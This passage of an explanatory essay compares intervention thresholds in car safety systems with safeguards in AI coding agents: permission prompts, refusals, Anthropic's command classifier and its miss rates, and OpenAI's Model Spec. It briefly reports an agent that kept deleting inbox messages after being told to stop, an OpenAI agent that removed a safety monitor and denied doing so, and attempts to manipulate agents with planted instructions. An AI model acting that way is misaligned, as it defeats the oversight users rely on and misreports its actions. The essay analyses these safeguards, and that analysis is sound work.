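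The same trade-off applies to speed limiters. In Reagan and Cicchino's survey, 25% of drivers accepted a limiter that acted at 1 to 2 mph over the limit, and 54% accepted one that acted at 10 mph over. If acceptance translated directly into use, the more lenient limiter would do more good overall only if it gave each driver more than 46% of the stricter one's benefit. That seems unlikely, since it would allow most ordinary speeding.

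The protection lost when drivers switch the system off can also be counted in *C*. Suppose a car has a one in ten chance, over its remaining life, of a crash that the system would prevent. Keeping the system on is then worth a tenth of *B*, or twice *C*. If one wrong intervention in 20 makes a driver switch it off for good, the lost protection adds only 10% to *C*, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to 5.2%. If half do, *C* doubles and the threshold rises to 9.1%. Occasional deactivations therefore justify making the system only slightly less sensitive.

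Certain drivers are also likely to get a large share of the wrong interventions. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (2022) simulated several warning settings. The settings that warned earlier gave an aggressive driver the most warnings, and most of these were false. The paper predicts that such a driver would end up switching the system off, but it did not test this on real people.

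### An override as evidence

A driver's override is evidence that the intervention was wrong. Suppose drivers in the earlier example override half of the 100 false interventions but only 5% of the 95 correct ones. They would override 50 false interventions and about 5 correct ones, so the chance that an intervention was correct would fall from 49% to about 9% once the driver had overridden it.

This is still above the 4.8% threshold, so a car that followed the rule would keep braking. It would yield only if overriding were more than 19 times likelier when the alarm was false. (The higher threshold that applies when a warning is available does not matter here, because the driver has already had the warning.)

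The true ratio could be much lower than ten. On the DLR test track, drivers resisted automatic steering whether or not there was an obstacle, so their resistance was almost no evidence of whether the system was right. A turn signal switched on before the braking started would be better evidence, because it cannot be a reflex response to the braking.

There are still good reasons to let drivers override the system. The calculation relies on the engineers' estimate of how often the system is wrong, which may not hold everywhere. Near a bridge that confuses the radar, false interventions might be ten times as common as they assumed. Only 9% of interventions there would be correct, and about 1% of the interventions that drivers overrode. The car would still be using 49% instead of 9% in its calculation, so only the driver could correct the mistake.

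Drivers may also know about a danger the model leaves out, such as a truck behind them that cannot stop. If this makes *C* twice as large as the engineers assumed, the threshold is 9.1%, and the car should yield even to an override that is no more likely than average to be right.

Taking the final decision away from drivers would also be unfair while the law still holds them responsible for the result. A carmaker that wanted its system to make the final decision could accept the liability too, but this would not help a driver who had been right about the danger and was overruled.

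Drivers can also value making the decision themselves, even when the car would have decided better. One way to include this is to add a penalty *A* to every intervention that a driver cannot override, whether it is right or wrong, which raises the threshold to (*C* + *A*)/(*B* + *C*). If *A* is as large as *C*, the threshold is 9.5%, and the car should yield. But it is hard to say what *A* should be, and some people would object to giving autonomy a numerical value. The argument is also much weaker when the person in danger is a pedestrian, who has not agreed to the driver's choice.

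A car can still require a firm, sustained movement before it lets the driver override it. It will then ignore more reflexes, and the overrides that remain will be better evidence, but a false intervention will last longer before the driver can stop it.

### Fitting the threshold to the driver

Wang, Sun and colleagues point out that collision warnings with a fixed threshold produce more false alarms for aggressive drivers and miss more hazards for cautious ones. They propose an algorithm that learns how each driver brakes.

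In *Potential benefits of an adaptive forward collision warning system*, Jamson, Lai and Carsten (2008) tested two warning systems on 45 drivers in a simulator. Both sounded an alarm when the gap to the vehicle ahead fell below a calculated warning distance. If both vehicles are assumed to brake at 5 m/s², this distance is the driver's speed times a reaction time, plus the difference between the two vehicles' braking distances. The standard system used a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for everyone, while the adaptive system used each driver's own, which averaged 0.97 seconds. At 50 mph, the adaptive system therefore warned the average driver about 12 metres closer to the vehicle ahead than the standard system did.

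To test safety, the researchers had a parked vehicle unexpectedly pull out. Drivers' smallest gap to it averaged 1.11 seconds without a warning system, 1.66 seconds with the standard system and 1.45 seconds with the adaptive one. The difference between the two systems was not statistically significant, but this does not prove that they were equally safe. Thrill-seeking drivers and those who reacted quickly preferred the adaptive system, while others rated the two about equally. These preferences matter because, in an American field trial that Jamson and colleagues cite, a third of drivers said they would have switched the warning off if they could.

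The adaptive system's main weakness is that it relies on drivers continuing to react quickly. Jamson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that later warnings might seem to endorse a less safe design. They also measured reaction time from the release of the accelerator to braking, which leaves out the time taken to notice the hazard. A driver looking at a phone loses most time at that stage. A system that detected distraction could warn earlier, but Reinmueller found that merely expecting to use such a system can make people drive worse.

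Adapting to a driver also requires enough data on that driver. *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (2014) estimates the range of each driver's braking response times, not just their average. When the estimate is poor, the system does little better than one based on the whole population. The method had not yet been tested on repeated reaction times from the same drivers.

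A system that learns from drivers' reactions may learn to delay warnings about dangerous driving. Suppose a driver who follows too closely would crash once in every 1,000 close approaches. If a crash does 10,000 times as much harm as a needless warning, the system should warn every time. But 999 of the 1,000 warnings will seem needless, and the driver will probably ignore many of them. An algorithm that treats each ignored warning as a false positive will delay the next one, and the error may not become apparent until the driver crashes.

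In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) tested a Porsche cruise control that chooses its own speed for curves and speed limits. When a driver intervened with the pedals, the adaptive version moved its speed at that place about halfway towards the driver's. For 43 drivers in a simulator, the share of time with an intervention fell from 55% with the standard version to 23% with the adaptive one, and satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everyone drove the standard version first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

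The standard version never exceeded the speed limit, but the adaptive one could if the driver had earlier pushed it to go faster. It also learned from accidental interventions, which some drivers found hard to undo. Schwager and colleagues recommend sorting interventions by their cause and learning only from those that a driver repeats. That would exclude accidental interventions, but the car could still learn to speed from a driver who does so habitually.

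One safeguard is to let personal data change *p* but not the values of *B* and *C*. A driver's reaction time affects the probability of a crash, whereas dislike of warnings does not. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients weigh the harms of a treatment differently from its benefits. If a driver could do the same and gave wrong braking five times its usual weight, the threshold would rise from 4.8% to 20%. The comparison with medicine is weak because a patient bears most of the consequences of the choice, while a driver shares them with everyone else on the road. Carmakers could also let a system warn drivers who react slowly as early as they need, but limit how far it delays warnings for those who react quickly.

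### Inputs that nobody has measured

The formula is simple, but no published study appears to have measured all of its inputs for any vehicle system. The closest evidence usually lacks one essential input.

| Input | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a crash without the intervention | Video reviews of automatic braking in trucks | What the driver would have done |
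| Cost of a wrong intervention | Complaints that allege crashes and injuries | The number of wrong interventions and their minor effects |
| Deactivations caused by wrong interventions | Settings observed at one moment | Settings before and after each intervention |
| How much likelier drivers are to override false interventions | Pedal and steering records | Which of the interventions were false |

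In the trucks that Grove and colleagues studied, 34% of automatic braking was needed, meaning that the driver had to act to avoid a crash. Some drivers might have acted in time without the system. If they would have coped with 95% of those events themselves, the probability of a crash without automatic braking was only 1.7%, which is below the 4.8% threshold even though 34% is far above it. That threshold comes from the example ratio of 20 to 1, so whether the braking was worthwhile depends on the actual values of *B* and *C*.

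Experts do not always agree on which interventions are correct. Betschinske and Peters define a required intervention in three ways, as one the driver would want, one that responds to a dangerous situation, or one that prevents a collision. They ran a simplified AEB system on traffic recorded by drones and had three engineers judge whether each of 204 interventions was correct. All three agreed in 73% of cases.

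Betschinske and Peters also classified the interventions with a fixed rule based on whether the paths would have collided. The rule counted 36 (18%) as correct and 168 as false. At least one engineer was unsure or disagreed on 21 of the 36 and 15 of the 168. The share of correct interventions would fall to 7% if those 21 were counted as false, or rise to 25% if those 15 were counted as correct. The engineers saw only a view from above, so video from the car might have reduced the disagreement.

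Without a measured false-positive rate, NHTSA had to assume that its AEB standard would leave the rate unchanged. Carmakers could help to measure the rate by running a more sensitive setting silently in customers' cars and recording when it would have braked. The records would show how many extra interventions the setting would cause, although they would not always show what the driver would have done, because the active system would sometimes brake later in the same event. Estimating the probability of a crash would be harder if the right threshold is very low, because few of the recorded events would end in one. If nothing else intervened, 1,000 events with a 4.8% crash probability would include about 48 crashes, whereas 100,000 events at 0.01% would include about ten.

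## AI assistants and agents that block a user's action

AI developers have published some figures that carmakers have not, including how often a safeguard blocks an action it should have allowed. Most of these figures concern coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software and run commands on a user's computer. A coding agent can delete files, send data elsewhere or change a system that other people depend on, so developers build in safeguards that can stop it.

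These safeguards do not always overrule the user. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acts against what the driver is doing, whereas a safeguard in a coding agent usually stops a command that the agent chose on the user's behalf and that the user may never have wanted. A permission prompt reverses the roles, because the machine acts and the person decides whether to stop it.

### Warnings, prompts, refusals and classifiers

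AI interventions range from mild to strong, much like those in vehicles. The mildest is a warning that lets the task continue. A stronger one is a request for confirmation, which pauses the agent until the user answers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several kinds of confirmation request. Some agents run freely inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and ask only before an action that would reach outside it. Others let the user approve a whole plan at once, or edit a command before approving it.

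A model can also refuse. The user cannot override a refusal directly, but can often do the job by hand.

Some developers add a classifier, a second model that checks commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the one in its coding agent, Claude Code. File reads skip this check, as do edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo. Most other commands go to a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags a command, the classifier examines it again in more detail. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to allow a dangerous command.

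After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If it is blocked three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the decisions go back to the user. Anthropic made this "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option in which a reviewer agent gives the final approval.

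### OpenAI's rules on intent and agency

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, covers when a model may go against its user. Under the 2025 version, models were to obey users and developers except in specific categories that required a refusal or a safer answer (OpenAI, 2025). The version of 29 October 2026 keeps the same basic order of authority but builds the guidance around five values. These are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation and describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

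A model that tries to follow a user's intent could end up overruling what the user actually typed. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that limits this. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, which is closer to a collision warning than to automatic braking. It should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made, because that would be "substituting its own judgment".

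The model should ask the user when something is unclear, sensitive or costly. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) gives OpenAI's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if its models chose which instructions to follow based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would become a judge of morality. But the Spec is evidence only of how OpenAI intends its models to behave. The company admits that they do not yet fully follow it, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that one of OpenAI's agents had recently removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

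### How people answer permission prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high rate is not in itself a sign of carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a single command. (They may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous.)

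Users also switch off permission prompts far more often than drivers switched off AEB. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Frequency probably explains much of the difference, because AEB rarely intervenes, while a developer may get dozens or hundreds of prompts a day.

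Some people who turn off approval prompts apparently still supervise the agent, stepping in when something looks wrong instead of approving every action. jc-aiwiki's summary of an earlier Anthropic study reports that full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among experienced ones, while interruptions of the agent rose from 5% to about 9%.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to see how well people catch dangerous commands. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while a classifier blocked 89% of them. Combining the two would have caught only 89.6%, because the testers caught six commands that the classifier missed.

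Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were probably more careless than real users would be, since they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic was also promoting the alternative.

A user's approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose users approve 97% of ordinary commands and 86% of dangerous ones, and one command in 100 is dangerous. An approved command then has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% for all commands.

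People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, 113 Americans from outside the software industry, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. The prompts described each action in plain language, and about two in five actions went too far, so participants had good reason to read the prompts. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones, which is closer to real use.

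Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action separately, although they felt just as much in control. Approving an action was not necessarily a mistake, since some participants may have wanted an unrequested $12 insurance policy.

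Developers' own accounts are consistent with hurried approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit or fatigue.

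### What a classifier blocks and misses

Anthropic ran its classifier on 10,000 real commands from its employees' sessions and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had attempted something dangerous that the user had not authorised. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 9% to 30%.

The fast filter alone would have missed 6.6% of dangerous commands and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. If 100 of every 100,000 commands are dangerous, the longer examination prevents about 8,100 wrong blocks but lets through about ten more dangerous commands. This is worthwhile as long as a missed dangerous command does less harm than about 780 wrong blocks.

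After a wrong block, the agent usually has to retry once. If each retry takes a minute, 780 retries take 13 hours of machine time. Losing an unneeded file does less harm than that, but losing a company's main database could do far more. By this calculation, the classifier should be stricter about commands that could destroy something important, even if that means blocking many harmless ones.

Under the same assumption about how rare danger is, the classifier would make about 83 correct blocks and 400 wrong ones. Anthropic notes that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, include a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a count of blocks, like a count of AEB activations, does not show how many were needed.

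Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The classifier's error rates do not apply to chatbots that refuse harmless questions, because a chatbot has to assess what a person might do with an answer rather than what a command will do.

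### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

The most obvious difference is that a car about to hit something has no time to ask the driver, whereas an agent can wait for an answer. But a user who leaves an agent running overnight may return to find that it stopped at the first question. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An agent can also act faster than a person can stop it. Yan describes a researcher whose agent began deleting messages from a real inbox and did not stop when told to.

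Many of an agent's actions can be undone, unlike most collisions. If the user can restore an earlier version of a file, a bad edit does little harm, so a high threshold for intervening makes sense. The threshold should be much lower for deleting the only copy of something. Wrongly blocking a command also usually does less harm than braking hard needlessly, which is another reason for a lower threshold. But blocking an urgent repair can be harmful.

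The harm often falls on someone other than the user. If an agent deletes a shared database, colleagues and customers lose data without having agreed to the risk. The argument for respecting the user's choice is weaker in such cases, as it is when a driver's choice endangers a pedestrian. Anthropic's default rules accordingly block changes to shared resources that the agent did not create.

AEB nearly always serves the driver's goal of avoiding a crash, and agents usually work toward the user's goal too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, users' most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. Refusing to help someone commit a crime is closer to speed limiting, because both oppose a deliberate choice.

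A user can also explain an action, for example by typing that a database belongs to a test that ended last week, while a driver can respond only with the pedals, the steering wheel and the turn signal. If the explanation is true and covers the action, it is much better evidence than a pressed accelerator. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated an overly vague approval as sufficient. A request to tidy up a code change, for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

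Some users, though, will lie to obtain something dangerous, and outsiders can plant instructions in web pages or files that the agent reads. Vehicle studies provide little evidence about this, since hardly anyone tries to deceive AEB. The nearest cases are drivers who defeated seat-belt interlocks, and most of them endangered mainly themselves. If any plausible explanation were enough to get any action approved, liars could get dangerous actions approved. This is a reason for a few absolute limits, such as Anthropic's rule that the classifier never approves sending secrets to an outside destination.

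In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to manipulate Anthropic's newest models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But the same models failed only 0.09% of the time on average with permission checks bypassed, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

| Lesson from vehicles | Evidence from AI systems | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
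| Frequent alerts lose people's attention | Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts | Established for coding agents |
| Reducing false positives adds missed hazards | The classifier's longer examination did both | Established for this classifier |
| People switch off systems that interrupt them often | Many users bypass prompts, but the records do not show why | Likely |
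| People forgive an unnecessary alert if they can see its cause | Lees and Lee tested this only with drivers | Analogy |
| Protection without an override does harm when the system misjudges the situation | Alzamili tested this only with drivers | Analogy |

### Deleting a database that appears to be in use

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to delete a database called "customers_old". The agent checks and finds that another program wrote to it a minute ago. The user may know about this program and plan to shut it down next, or may have forgotten that the billing system still depends on the database. The agent is in much the same position as the car behind the delivery van, because it has detected something real but does not know the person's plan.

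The costs below are invented. They are based on a 10% chance that the user is mistaken and a loss of $50,000 if the database is deleted without a copy.

| Response | Further assumption | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | None | $5,000 |
| Show a routine permission prompt | 86% of mistaken users approve | $4,300 |
| Warn that a program is using the database | Half of mistaken users go ahead | $2,500 |
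| Make a backup and wait a day | $50 for storage and delay, and $2,000 to restore the service if the user was mistaken | $250 |
| Refuse | $100 of extra work, and half of mistaken users delete it by hand | $2,600 |

Evidence from vehicles gives some support to complying with the user. Most of the automatic braking in the trucks that Grove and colleagues studied was unnecessary, and a recent connection to the database likewise doesn't prove that the user is making a mistake. But automatic emergency braking also prevents many crashes, so people do overlook hazards that a machine can detect. Neither finding shows how often users are wrong about databases.

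The case for a warning is stronger. Drivers in Lees and Lee's study tolerated unnecessary warnings when they could see the cause. By analogy, the agent should name the program and the time of its last write instead of only asking for permission to run a command. There is also direct evidence that users want to be asked. In Wu and colleagues' study, 65% of developers wanted a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. But users may not read the question. In Yan's experiment, about 35% of people who decided on every action approved the permanent deletion of an old work file that nobody had asked the assistant to delete.

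Delaying an action to make a backup has no real counterpart in a car, because the state before a crash cannot be restored. The vehicle evidence supports this option only through the cost threshold. With the figures above, making a backup is better than complying whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds about 0.1%. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts could show whether an action is recoverable, which would also help the user decide.

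However, a backup will not contain anything written after the agent made it, and deleting the database will still stop the billing system. The agent could first disconnect the database, wait to see what fails, and delete it later. If the user has a legal duty to erase the data, keeping a copy would leave that duty unmet.

Refusing to delete a database has the weakest support when the database belongs to the user. In Alzamili's simulator, steering protection without an override led to more crashes when the situation went beyond the system's limits. An agent that sees only a recent connection may also misunderstand its situation. A user who is refused may delete the database by hand, possibly without a backup, just as many owners of cars with seat-belt interlocks defeated the device. Refusing, or asking for the owner's approval, makes more sense if the database belongs to someone else.

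A separate classifier might not catch the mistake. In the design Anthropic described, the classifier does not receive the results of the agent's commands, so it would receive the instruction to delete the database but not the evidence that a program was using it. Anthropic has since given the classifier information about the state of a project before commands that could discard unsaved work. Without a similar check for databases, the agent itself would have to warn the user.
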